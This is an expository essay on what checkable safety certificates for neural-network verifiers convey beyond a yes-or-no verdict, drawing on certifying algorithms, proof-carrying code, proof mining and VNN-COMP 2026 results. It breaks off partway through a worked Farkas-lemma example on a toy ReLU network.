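# What a Checkable Safety Certificate for an AI System Conveys Beyond a Yes-or-No Verdict

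## What is a certificate, and how does it differ from a verdict?

In formal verification, a certificate is an object that accompanies an answer and lets other people confirm it. It may be a list of numbers, a formal proof or a mathematical function. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that tries to establish by mathematical proof, and not only by testing, that a program or machine-learning model behaves acceptably in all specified circumstances. Many of its tools answer only yes or no. Since the 1990s some researchers have argued that such an answer is not enough when the tool is complicated, because the person who receives a "yes" usually cannot tell whether it is correct.

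### From a safety property to a search

A neural network computes output numbers from input numbers in layers. Each node in a layer forms a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple fixed function. In many networks that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights, and once it ends, the network is an ordinary mathematical function N that people can prove theorems about.

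A safety property of N has the form

for every x in X, N(x) lies in S,

where X is a set of inputs and S is the set of acceptable outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give an example from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose networks have become a standard test case. From five measurements, among them the distance to another aircraft and the relative speeds, the network selects one of five advisories: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". One property that the system's engineers wrote down is that the network never selects "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Here X contains every set of measurements that fits the description, and S contains the other four advisories.

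X contains infinitely many distances, so nobody can test every input. The property fails exactly when some x in X has an output outside S, so the software that settles the question looks for one. SAT, for "satisfiable", means that a violating input exists. UNSAT means that none does, so the property holds. Either answer alone is a verdict. Researchers usually call the software a verifier, but "solver" is a better name because a different program may do the checking.

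Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, use a toy network that is small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and computes its output y in four steps:

- b1 = x1 − x2
- f1 = ReLU(b1)
- b2 = −2·f1
- y = ReLU(b2)

The input x1 ranges over [2, 3] and x2 over [−1, 1]. Can y lie in [0.25, 0.5]?

It cannot. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 2 − 1 = 1, so f1 is at least 1, b2 is at most −2, and the last ReLU returns zero. Every permitted input gives y = 0, so the verdict is UNSAT. This kind of reasoning quickly becomes unmanageable in a network of realistic size. Each ReLU either passes its input through or blocks it, so every additional one can double the number of combinations, and solvers need elaborate shortcuts to avoid checking them all.

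### What the recipient has to trust

Suppose the question had been whether y can equal 0. A solver could answer SAT and return the input (2, 0). Anyone can then run the network on that input and confirm that b1 is 2, f1 is 2, b2 is −4 and y is 0. This check doesn't depend on how the solver found the input or whether the solver is any good. An object that proves an existence claim by example is called a witness, and a witness that a safety property fails is called a counterexample.

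There is no equally convenient evidence for an UNSAT answer. *Certifying Model Checkers* (2001), a paper on tools that check how programs behave over time, described the same imbalance. Most such tools produced a counterexample, a "certificate of badness", when a check failed, but nothing when it succeeded. For safety, evidence matters more when a check succeeds, because people will rely on that result when they put a system to use.

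*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons not to trust a solver's UNSAT without checking it. Even the best solvers may contain programming errors, and for speed they use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers at each step. Either can lead a solver to miss a violating input, and an attacker might exploit the rounding. One remedy would be to prove the solver correct, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) reports that this would be close to infeasible for a mature solver, which is a large library that runs on several platforms.

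A recipient who gets only the verdict, whether a regulator, a customer or another developer, has to trust the solver's algorithm, code and arithmetic. If someone else ran the solver, the recipient also has to trust that this person gave it the right network and reported the result honestly.

A certificate is an object that the solver delivers along with its verdict. A smaller program, the checker, reads the question, the verdict and the certificate, and either accepts or rejects. (For networks built from ReLUs, the certificate typically contains multipliers that combine the network's linear constraints into an obvious contradiction.) The recipient therefore doesn't have to trust the solver or whoever ran it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) makes this its central design goal, allowing untrusted solvers so long as the certificates are small,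 explicit and machine-checkable. The recipient must still trust that the checker works, that the argument that an accepted certificate implies the property is right, and that the statement given to the checker describes the network and the property the recipient cares about.

The checker is also a program, so it could itself contain errors. Komendantskaya says it should be much simpler than the solver and come with strong guarantees that its code is correct. The first checker for Marabou, a leading solver for neural networks, met only the first of these conditions. It was written in C++, which left doubts about rounding and coding errors, though smaller ones than with the solver. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a theorem prover with exact arithmetic in which one can both run a program and prove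 it correct. The recipient still has to trust some software, but it is now Imandra, a general-purpose tool, rather than a specialised solver full of numerical shortcuts.

### Why checking has to be easier than finding

Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. In graph theory this is called two-colouring. Guests are points, quarrels are lines between them, and every line must join points of different colours. The host enters the guest list into a program, which returns the answer that no seating works.

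A good certificate for that answer is an odd cycle. Suppose Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cleo, Cleo with Dev, Dev with Eve, and Eve with Ann. If Ann sits at the first table, Ben must sit at the second, Cleo at the first, Dev at the second and Eve at the first, which puts Eve at the same table as Ann. To check the certificate, the host confirms that these five quarrels are on the list, form a loop and are odd in number. The check is no harder to understand with ten thousand guests. If the program answers that a seating exists, the certificate is the seating plan.

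*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses two-colouring as its first example and explains who needs to know the theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle. The programmer needs it to be sure that a certificate will always be available. The host, who receives the certificate, only has to see why this cycle rules out a seating.

They call an algorithm certifying if, for an input x, it returns an answer y and a certificate w that meets two requirements. Deciding whether w is valid must be trivial, and there must be a simple proof that y is correct whenever w is valid. (They also call w a "witness", but that word better suits the narrower idea above.) These requirements rule out two ways of cheating. The first is to provide a complete log of the program's run as the certificate. Replaying the log is easy, but it shows only what the program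 did. Showing that the answer is correct would still require a proof that the program is correct, which was missing in the first place. The second is to provide no certificate and a "checker" that solves the problem again from scratch. The proof is then trivial, but the checker is as complicated as the solver and deserves no more trust.

McConnell and colleagues give a short argument that confirming a bare verdict takes essentially as long as finding it. Suppose a fast checker existed for some yes-or-no question. Anyone could give it the input with "yes", then the input with "no", and see which one it accepts. That would solve the problem in about the time of two checks. Checking can therefore be much faster than solving only if the checker is also given a certificate. This seems to me the best reason for treating a certificate as more than an optional addition to the verdict.

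The size of the saving depends on the problem. Two-colouring is easy to solve, so its certificate mostly protects against programming errors. The gap between solving and checking is wider for harder problems. In LEDA, Mehlhorn and Näher's algorithm library, the program that finds a largest possible set of non-overlapping pairs in a graph has 280 lines of code, and its checker has 26. For neural networks, Isac and colleagues found in their 2022 experiments on ACAS Xu that checking a certificate was usually considerably faster than answering the original question. Certificates for UNSAT can still grow very large, and complexity theory gives reason to doubt that short ones always exist.

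A certificate covers one answer to one question. If the checker accepts it, the recipient knows that this answer is right but learns nothing certain about the solver's next one. If the checker rejects it, the verdict may still be true, since the solver may have found the right answer but produced a faulty certificate.

### Where the idea comes from

Certifying algorithms owe much to a bug in the LEDA software library. In 1991 a program was added to LEDA that tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any lines crossing. The program followed a well-known algorithm that was known to be correct. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. They needed some days to find the mistake. According to McConnell and colleagues, the larger lesson was that such a question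 "deserves more than a yes-no answer". The program already supplied an embedding when it answered "planar", but users had been accepting "non-planar" on the algorithm's reputation. The later version supported a "non-planar" answer by also returning a pattern within the graph that no planar graph can contain.

The survey traces the idea back to a medieval method for partially checking a multiplication. By 2010 its authors knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. The approach is also in current use for ordinary software. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025), a talk on tools that verify programs, starts from the survey's scheme of program, witness and checker.

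Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed proof-carrying code so that a host could run code from a supplier it had no reason to trust, whereas LEDA's users were worried about honest mistakes. Their test case was the packet filter, a small program that picks out the network traffic an application wants. Filters work fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty or malicious one can do the most damage. The kernel's designers first publish a safety policy, a formal statement of what foreign code may do. The supplier writes the filter, proves that it obeys the policy and attaches the proof. The host runs a small checker over the proof and, if the proof passes, runs the code with no further safety checks. Checking took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was needed only once per filter.

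The usual alternative was a digital signature showing who had produced the code. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, the fuller account that followed in 1997, Necula objected that a signature rests on personal authority, and that even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act in bad faith. A proof is about the code itself. Tampering with the code or the proof will usually make the check fail, and if the altered pair still passes, the altered code is also safe. The host needs to trust only the checker and the soundness of its own policy.

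Necula, in a later textbook chapter also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, compares two ways to divide the work between the supplier of a program and the host that checks it. One makes the host's checking software as small as possible and leaves nearly all the work to the supplier, who must send very detailed proofs. The other requires less work from the supplier and has handled very large programs, but its checker is more complex and therefore somewhat less trustworthy. Anyone who wants a developer to certify a neural network for an outsider faces the same trade-off.

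### Four senses of "more than a verdict"

Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should give its users more than a yes or no. "More" can mean several things, and a certificate that supplies one may not supply the others.

Conveying more than a verdict can mean giving the recipient better grounds for belief. The recipient still learns only that the property holds, but now has a reason to accept this that does not depend on the solver. Both traditions set out to provide such a reason.

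A certificate can also provide data that the verdict leaves out. For example, the greatest common divisor of 21 and 15 is 3. A certifying algorithm also returns the equation 3 = 3·15 − 2·21, which shows that any number dividing both 21 and 15 must also divide 3. The coefficients 3 and −2 are additional facts about the two numbers that may be useful. A certificate for a network might likewise contain numbers or sets that help answer questions other than the one the solver was given.

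A certificate can be valid without explaining its conclusion to a person. The loop from Ann to Eve does show the host why no seating works. Necula's textbook chapter describes the attached proof as an "explanation" of why the code is safe, and the quotation marks are sensible because a simple program, rather than a person, has to check it. A proof with a million steps may pass that check without helping anyone understand why the code is safe.

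Finally, a certificate may supply an algorithm that the recipient can run. Komendantskaya discusses a car following another that moves at constant speed. The safety argument requires the gap between the cars to exceed v²/2B, where v is the speed at which the gap is closing and B is the braking deceleration. A computer in the car can check this condition as it drives, so the condition can also serve as a rule for when to brake.

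In practice, grounds for belief, data, an explanation and an algorithm don't always come together. Cryptographers have designed zero-knowledge proofs to supply only grounds for belief, while a log of a solver's run contains plenty of data but gives poor grounds for belief. A recipient who already trusts the solver completely doesn't need more grounds for belief, so the value of a certificate to that recipient depends entirely on whether it also provides data, an explanation or an algorithm.

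## What can a proof tell you beyond the truth of what it proves?

In the early 1950s, the logician Georg Kreisel asked what more we know when someone has proved a theorem by restricted means than when we merely know that it is true. "Restricted means" are a fixed set of axioms and rules, such as those of ordinary arithmetic.

Kreisel thought a proof's validity was "only a small part of the significant knowledge" in it, according to Ulrich Kohlenbach (2022) in *Kreisel's 'shift of emphasis' and contemporary proof mining*. David Hilbert and his school had developed methods for transforming proofs because they wanted to show that mathematics is free of contradictions. Kreisel had no serious doubts about the mathematics in everyday use, and wanted to use the same methods to get new results. Since the 1990s, Kohlenbach and others have turned his idea into a research programme called proof mining.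 Sipoş (2026), in *Further quantitative moduli around uniform convexity*, describes it as using the tools of logic to uncover additional information, typically quantitative, in proofs from mainstream mathematics. *Proof mining and probability theory* (2024) reports hundreds of applications.

### Three proofs of one theorem

For every number x there is a prime larger than x. Kohlenbach (1998), in *Proof Interpretations*, compares three proofs of this.

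Euclid proves that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying all the primes up to x together and adding 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must all be larger than x. The proof also limits how far you have to search for a prime larger than x, since there is always one no greater than 1 + x!, where x! is the product of all whole numbers up to x.

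Euler proves by contradiction that there are infinitely many primes. If there were only finitely many, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … could never exceed some fixed number x, yet it grows without limit. The argument doesn't mention a next prime, but working out how soon the sum passes x shows that the next prime is at most roughly e^(x − 0.58).

The third proof counts the numbers up to N whose prime factors are all among the first j primes. Each such number is a square multiplied by a product of different primes from those j. There are at most √N possible squares and 2^j possible products, so at most 2^j·√N such numbers. When N is 4^j + 1, this bound is less than N, so some number up to N has a prime factor that is not among the first j primes. The next prime is therefore at most 4^j + 1.

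For x = 100, the next prime is 101. Euclid's bound has 158 digits, Euler's has 44 and the third has 16. Someone who knew only that the theorem was true could still find a prime above 100 by testing 101, 102 and so on. The theorem guarantees that this search ends, and the proofs add a limit on how long it can take.

The restriction in Kreisel's question matters here too. Kreisel worked out which functions can be proved to give an answer for every input using only Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A proof from those axioms therefore limits how fast the answers can grow. *The Art of Measuring the Strength of Theories* (Rathjen, 2023) describes a theorem beyond that limit, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. It concerns Goodstein sequences, in which one writes a number in powers of a base, replaces the base with the next larger one, subtracts 1 and repeats. Every such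 sequence eventually reaches zero, but even one that starts at 4 first climbs to gigantic numbers.

### The form of the statement decides what there is to find

Consider a tank that holds up to 10 litres of water. The level is a whole number of litres from 0 to 10, and each minute a pump must either add or remove 3 litres. An action is safe if the new level is in this range.

Suppose the pump always adds. Then some level is unsafe, and the obvious way to prove it is to name one, such as level 8, where the tank would have to hold 11 litres. This proof gives you a specific unsafe level in addition to showing that one exists.

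Now suppose we can choose whether the pump adds or removes liquid. Every level has a safe action, because adding at 5 litres or below leaves at most 8 litres, and removing at 6 or above leaves at least 3. This proof contains a function from levels to safe actions: add at 5 or below, otherwise remove.

Finally, we can build that rule into the pump and ask whether every level is safe. The same arithmetic shows that it is, but there is no longer an action to find, because the rule is already part of the statement. Kohlenbach calls the problem of extracting data from such purely universal statements "empty".

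A trained network is in the same position as the pump with its rule built in. Training has already settled the output for each input, so a safety property of the network is purely universal and its proof has no witness to give. (Some certificates for controllers prove that a safe action always exists, and those can supply a control rule.)

Adding another "for every" to a for-all-there-exists statement can make the witness impossible to compute. For every computer program there is a number y such that, for every z, the program either halts within y steps or does not halt within z steps. This is trivially true, because y can be the number of steps the program takes if it halts, and any number if it never halts. But anyone who could compute a suitable y could run the program for y steps and learn whether it ever halts. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this for every program.

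Claims that a process settles down have this longer form: for every tolerance, there is a time after which the process stays within that tolerance at every later time. For example, a quantity that starts at 1, never rises and never falls below 0 must eventually settle. But it could stay level for a billion steps and then drop, so nobody can compute from this description when it will have settled for good. We can, however, guarantee that the first 8,000 steps include 1,000 consecutive steps during which the quantity falls by no more than 1/8. If we divide the 8,000 steps into eight equal stretches, the quantity can't fall by more than 1/8 in every stretch, because it would then fall by more than 1 in total.

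The mathematician Terence Tao named this weaker kind of convergence metastability, though Kreisel had treated essentially the same example decades earlier. *A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem* (2024) applies it to a result used to prove that stochastic gradient descent, a standard way of training neural networks, converges. The paper bounds the number of steps until an algorithm finds an approximate solution. *An abstract effective convergence theorem for stochastic processes* (2025) explains that the general result cannot give a full rate of convergence, because it covers processes that converge arbitrarily slowly. The later paper obtains explicit rates under further assumptions.

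### How to read a proof as a program

Extraction is easiest when the proof is constructive, meaning that it shows how to build whatever it says exists. The Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov interpretation, named after three mathematicians, explains what such a proof consists of:

- A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" picks one of the two and proves it.
- A proof of "if A then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
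- A proof of "for every x, A(x)" is a procedure that takes any x and returns a proof of A(x).
- A proof of "there is an x such that A(x)" is a particular x and a proof that A holds for it.

A constructive proof that every level has a safe action is therefore a procedure that takes a level and returns an action, along with a proof that the action is safe. The division into "5 or below" and "6 or above" becomes an if-then instruction. In longer proofs, an argument by induction becomes a loop. Kreisel's modified realizability formalizes this idea, including the point that universal statements have nothing to extract. For any formula built without "or" and "there is", the method extracts an empty list.

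Mathematicians also accept proofs that break these rules. One such proof shows that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational. If √2^√2 is rational, let a and b both be √2. If it is irrational, let a be √2^√2 and b be √2, so that a^b is √2², which is 2. A suitable pair exists in either case, but the proof doesn't show which pair it is. A much deeper theorem, due to Gelfond and Schneider, shows that √2^√2 is irrational, so the second pair is the one that works.

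Rathjen gives an example of a proof that shows an algorithm exists without supplying it. A network of points and lines is knotless if it can be arranged in space so that none of its loops is knotted. The graph minor theorem, whose proof runs to well over 500 pages, implies that a finite list of forbidden patterns identifies the knotless networks, and therefore that a reasonably fast algorithm for recognising them exists. But the theorem doesn't provide the list, and when Rathjen wrote in 2023 nobody knew such an algorithm.

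### Getting witnesses out of indirect proofs

No finite calculation on a candidate can confirm that a number is irrational or that an algorithm is right about every network, so neither example is a for-all-there-exists statement whose last part a calculation can check. When a statement does have this form, even an indirect proof of it contains a witness, and Kurt Gödel's work provides a general two-stage method for extracting it.

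The first, the negative translation, turns the proof that some y passes the test into a constructive proof of a weaker conclusion, that it is impossible for no y to pass.

In the second stage, Gödel's functional interpretation rewrites each statement in the proof as "there is a response that meets every challenge", where a calculation decides whether a response meets a challenge. One then works through the proof line by line, building the response for each line from the responses for earlier ones. "If A then B" requires two functions. One turns a response for A into a response for B. The other goes backwards, turning any challenge that defeats the response for B into one that defeats the response for A. This backward function identifies where an assumption fails, which an argument by contradiction leaves implicit.

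The interpretation also removes the double negative at the end, because it gives the same meaning to "it is impossible for no y to pass" and "some y passes" when a calculation can decide the test. The result is a program t for which t(x) passes the test for every x. Kohlenbach proves this for any such theorem of classical arithmetic, even when the arithmetic is extended to functions of functions.

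Kohlenbach (2016), in *Proof Mining*, gives an example from Ulrich Berger that uses Herbrand's theorem, an older and simpler relative of Gödel's method. In a slightly simplified version, someone proposes a function f from whole numbers to whole numbers and claims that f(f(x) + 1) = x for every x. No such function exists. If one did, we could recover x from f(x), so f would never give the same output for two different inputs. But substituting x = f(0) gives f(f(f(0)) + 1) = f(0), so f has the same output at f(f(0)) + 1 as at 0, and f(f(0)) + 1 is not 0.

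The proof shows that every f fails at some input but doesn't identify which one. Analysing the proof gives three candidates: 0, f(0) and f(f(0)) + 1. Suppose f met the condition at all three. Success at f(0) means that f(f(f(0)) + 1) = f(0). Substituting this into the condition for the third candidate gives f(f(0) + 1) = f(f(0)) + 1. But success at 0 means that f(f(0) + 1) = 0, so f(f(0)) + 1 = 0, which is impossible for whole numbers. A tester therefore needs to try only these three inputs, whatever f is. For instance, if f always returns 0, it passes at 0 and fails at 1.

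Real proofs take much more work. *Proof Theory* (2017) points out that mathematicians don't write their proofs in formal systems, so whoever analyses one has to understand both the logic and the field it comes from. J. E. Littlewood had proved, without giving a bound, that a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x does not always err in the same direction. Kreisel claimed early on that he had extracted a bound on where the direction first changes, but Feferman (1998) reported in *Kreisel's "unwinding" program* that the expected details were "either problematic or simply missing". Other extractions are more firmly established. Roth proved in 1955 that an irrational number that solves a polynomial equation has only finitely many exceptionally good approximations by fractions, and in the 1980s Horst Luckhardt extracted an explicit limit on how many.

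Readers can catch errors of this kind. Kohlenbach notes that the extracted result always comes with an ordinary mathematical proof, which readers can check without relying on the logical theory that produced it. Similarly, the recipient of a certificate can check it without trusting the solver.

### When nothing is said to exist

Rathjen remarks in *How can we classify universal theorems (that is, of the Fermat's-last-theorem type)?* that Kreisel's question still seems to have "no good answer" for purely universal theorems. The logician Harvey Friedman has called this one of the few great mysteries in the foundations of mathematics. The standard example of such a theorem is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that x^p + y^p never equals z^p when x, y, z and p are positive whole numbers and p is at least 3.

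Proof miners generally ignore the proofs of universal statements. Kreisel advised leaving the proof of a universal lemma out of the analysis of a longer argument, because the extraction only requires that the lemma be true. A reliable verdict that the lemma is true therefore serves this purpose as well as a proof does.

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about the distribution of primes that is equivalent to a purely universal statement about whole numbers. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of it, found with the AI model Claude, as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after several independently written checkers had accepted it. Number theorists had already derived many results on the assumption that the hypothesis holds.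 Those results are now theorems, but a trustworthy "yes" would have established them just as well. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and reserve the word "proof" for arguments that give people understanding. This dispute is about explanation, and the grounds for believing the hypothesis are excellent.

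A safety property has the same logical form as these theorems, so a recipient shouldn't expect a witness from its certificate. A particular proof may still contain other information. The argument for the pump with its rule built in showed that the level after one minute is always between 3 and 8, a tighter range than safety requires. Safety can also be proved another way. The tank can overflow only if the pump adds at 8 or above, and the pump never adds above 5. The tank can run dry only if the pump removes at 2 or below, and the pump never removes below 6. This proof doesn't give the range, but it shows that the switching point could move, because adding is safe at any level up to 7 and removing is safe from 3 upwards. Weakening a theorem's assumptions in this way is a recognised aim of proof mining.

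Both proofs establish the same safety property, so the recipient could not tell from the property alone which extra fact to expect. This seems to be what Rathjen's remark means in practice for safety. A proof is not guaranteed in general to convey anything more than the truth of what it proves, so one has to look at the kind of proof a solver produces.

### Many verdicts can add up to a witness

The line between a verdict and a witness is less firm when the recipient can ask more than one question. Suppose an oracle, a device that always answers correctly, says only whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. Give it this formula:

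(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not a or not c) and (not b or c)

The oracle's first answer is yes. If we set a to true and ask again, the answer is no, because c would have to be both true and false, so a must be false. With a false, the answer is yes when we set b to true, and still yes when we also set c to true. These four answers give a complete solution, which anyone can check by substitution. A formula with n variables takes at most n + 1 questions, although it has 2^n possible assignments. Computer scientists call this method a search-to-decision reduction.

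The same approach finds counterexamples for networks. After a SAT verdict, a user can split the set of inputs in half and have the verifier check the first half for a violation. The user keeps the first half if it contains one and the second half otherwise, then repeats the process until one input remains. If each of an ACAS Xu network's five input measurements is a 32-bit number, 160 further verdicts are enough to isolate a violating input.

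After an UNSAT verdict, splitting the input set gives no new information, because a property that holds for the whole set holds for every part of it. Asking about a different property still can. If an oracle answers no to "can the tank reach 9 litres after a minute?" and yes to "can it reach 8?", the recipient learns that the highest possible level is at least 8 litres but below 9, without receiving any proof. What a recipient learns therefore depends partly on what they can ask and compute. Cryptographers have made this idea precise in their definition of knowledge.

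With enough patience, a recipient could even obtain a certificate by questioning the oracle. "There is a valid certificate of at most a million bits" is an existential statement, and a fast checker can test any candidate, so the recipient can translate the statement into a formula for the oracle. If the answer is yes, the recipient asks whether some valid certificate starts with 0, and continues one bit at a time. The resulting certificate is a witness to the existence of a proof, but the safety property itself is still not an existential statement.

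## What evidence comes with a verdict on a neural network?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, and it also shows the developer an input that the network handles wrongly. Isac and colleagues list network repair among the uses of Marabou, the solver they extended in 2022. In repair, the developer looks for a small change to the weights that makes the output for that input acceptable. The developer can also add violating inputs, with the correct outputs, to the training data and continue training.

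After either treatment the developer has to run the solver again, because a change that corrects one input may leave its neighbours wrong or make the network fail on an input it used to handle well. It is also hard to tell from a single counterexample how common violations are. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that NNV, a solver from Vanderbilt University, can compute and display the complete set of violating inputs.

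VNN-COMP is an annual contest for solvers. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every solver on hardware of equal cost. In 2026 there were 13 solvers and 3,373 problems in the main track. The contest's rules are a good guide to what researchers in the field accept as evidence.

### When does a counterexample count?

Running the network is not always a decisive test, because computers round their results at each step. When an output lies very close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, two programs that run the same network can place it on different sides. Earlier editions of the contest allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small fixed amount.

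That changes the question, as the toy network from the first section shows. With only its first ReLU, the network outputs f1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 is in [2, 3] and x2 is in [−1, 1] as before. Suppose the solver must decide whether f1 can be 0.99995 or less. Within the input range it can't, because x1 − x2 is never below 1. But a solver that may overstep the range by 0.0001 can return x1 = 1.9999 and x2 = 1, which gives f1 = 0.9999. UNSAT is then correct for the property as written and SAT is correct for the relaxed version, so the contest could have had to accept both answers.

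For 2026 the organisers stopped allowing tolerance on the input. They run the network on the solver's submitted input, using a fixed version of a standard program, and ignore the output the solver reported. The counterexample is correct if the input lies exactly within the permitted set and the computed output is a violation. If the output misses being a violation by no more than 0.0001, the solver still earns full points, but the organisers do not use its counterexample to mark other solvers' UNSAT answers as wrong.

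A solver that returned x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 in the example above, where f1 is exactly 1, would therefore get full points for a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The organisers' own run also rounds, so an input exactly on the boundary may still fall on the other side of it on a different computer.

### UNSAT answers need no evidence

A correct answer, whether SAT or UNSAT, earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a solver that gives up or runs out of time gets zero. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When solvers disagree, a SAT answer stands only if the solver that gave it has supplied a valid counterexample. A solver that answers UNSAT submits no evidence and keeps its points unless a competitor produces a valid counterexample.

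SobolBox, which finished twelfth, is an extreme case. It samples the input range, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and can answer UNSAT if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. These answers are, in its author's words, "high-confidence but unsound", because the search may have missed a violation. The contest credited SobolBox with 204 UNSAT answers.

The main track ended as follows:

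| Solver | Place | Problems solved | Of these, UNSAT | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 1,947 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 1,586 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | none listed |
| CORA | 6 | 1,776 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | 7 | 2,048 | 1,026 | none listed |
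| n2v | 8 | 1,677 | 632 | none listed |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 559 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 254 | 955 |

The last column combines wrong answers with SAT answers that lacked a counterexample, so it does not show how often a solver declared an unsafe network safe. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor showing to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which made them invalid. The column also omits any false UNSAT answer that no competitor refuted.

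Two sets of problems in the contest address this gap. SoundnessBench contains networks with deliberately planted violations that the usual search methods have trouble finding. SAT ReLU consists of 100 logical formulas rewritten as networks, half of them satisfiable and half not, so the right answers are already known. These tests can expose an unreliable solver, but they cannot confirm its answer about a network whose safety is actually in doubt.

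Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. They call the solver "vibe-coded", which usually means that the programmer describes what a program should do and leaves the code to the AI. Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, which draws on a long series of research papers, and the organisers list no incorrect results for Vibecheck. That record is good evidence that Vibecheck is usually right, but weaker evidence that any particular one of its 1,947 UNSAT answers is correct. Developers who left the code to an AI may also be less able to vouch for such an answer themselves. With a certificate, that would hardly matter, because a checker tests a proof the same way regardless of who wrote the solver.

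Contests for software and hardware verifiers already require witnesses, which in those fields also include evidence that a program is correct. Standard formats let one tool check another's work. For example, in *Circuit-Based Program Verification*, Chien, Lee and colleagues (2026) verify C programs by translating them into circuits for hardware verifiers. They then translate any counterexample back into the standard software format so that independent tools can check it. For neural networks, Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory UNSAT proofs as "a longer term goal".

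### From a network to linear constraints

The technique for producing such proofs already exists. It mainly uses linear constraints, each of which fixes or limits a weighted sum of variables. Most of a ReLU network consists of weighted sums, so most of it translates directly into these constraints.

The original question about the toy network was whether its output y can lie in [0.25, 0.5]. If f2 stands for the output of the last ReLU, the weighted sums give three equations:

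1. x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
2. −2·f1 − b2 = 0
3. f2 − y = 0

The ranges are 2 to 3 for x1, −1 to 1 for x2 and 0.25 to 0.5 for y. A y value in that range would violate the property, so the property holds if no values satisfy all the constraints at once.

A solver can first try the equations and ranges without the ReLUs, because fast methods exist for purely linear problems. If these constraints contradict each other, the answer is UNSAT. Here they don't, since the values x1 = 2, x2 = 0, b1 = 2, f1 = 0, b2 = 0 and f2 = y = 0.25 satisfy all of them. But the network can't produce these values, because f1 must equal ReLU(b1), which is 2, not 0.

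The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases: the ReLU is inactive, with an input b of at most 0 and an output f equal to 0, or it is active, with b at least 0 and f equal to b. Both cases are linear, so the solver can again use a fast method on each. If a case still has a solution that violates another ReLU's constraint, the solver splits on that ReLU too. These splits form a tree, with the original question at the root and a branch for each case. When every branch ends in a contradiction, the answer is UNSAT.

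The certificate has to prove each of these contradictions, and it can do so compactly using a theorem called Farkas' lemma. The proof is a list of multipliers, one per equation, called a Farkas vector. A checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results. Since every equation has zero on the right, any solution must make the total zero. The checker then computes the largest value the total can take within the permitted ranges, using the upper end of the range for each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower end for each variable with a negative one. If this largest value is below zero, there is no solution.

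Farkas' lemma also guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution. As with the odd cycle in two-colouring, the recipient doesn't need this guarantee to check the evidence. They only have to see that a sum that must be zero cannot also be negative.

### The three leaves of the toy proof

The toy network has two ReLUs, and the proof tree that Isac and colleagues give for it has three end points, or leaves.

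Suppose the first ReLU is inactive, so that b1 is at most 0. The certificate supplies the vector (−1, 0, 0), which means that we multiply equation 1 by −1 and ignore the others:

−x1 + x2 + b1 = 0

The left side is largest when x1 is 2, x2 is 1 and b1 is 0. Its value is then −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so it can never be zero.

Suppose instead that the first ReLU is active. This adds a fourth equation, b1 − f1 = 0, but the linear constraints still have a solution because nothing yet connects b2 to f2. The solver therefore splits on the second ReLU.

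If the second ReLU is inactive, f2 is 0, but equation 3 requires f2 to equal y, which must be at least 0.25. The certificate marks this leaf with only the name f2, the variable whose limits conflict. The multiplier method gives the same result: with a multiplier of 1, the left side of equation 3 is at most 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so it cannot equal 0.

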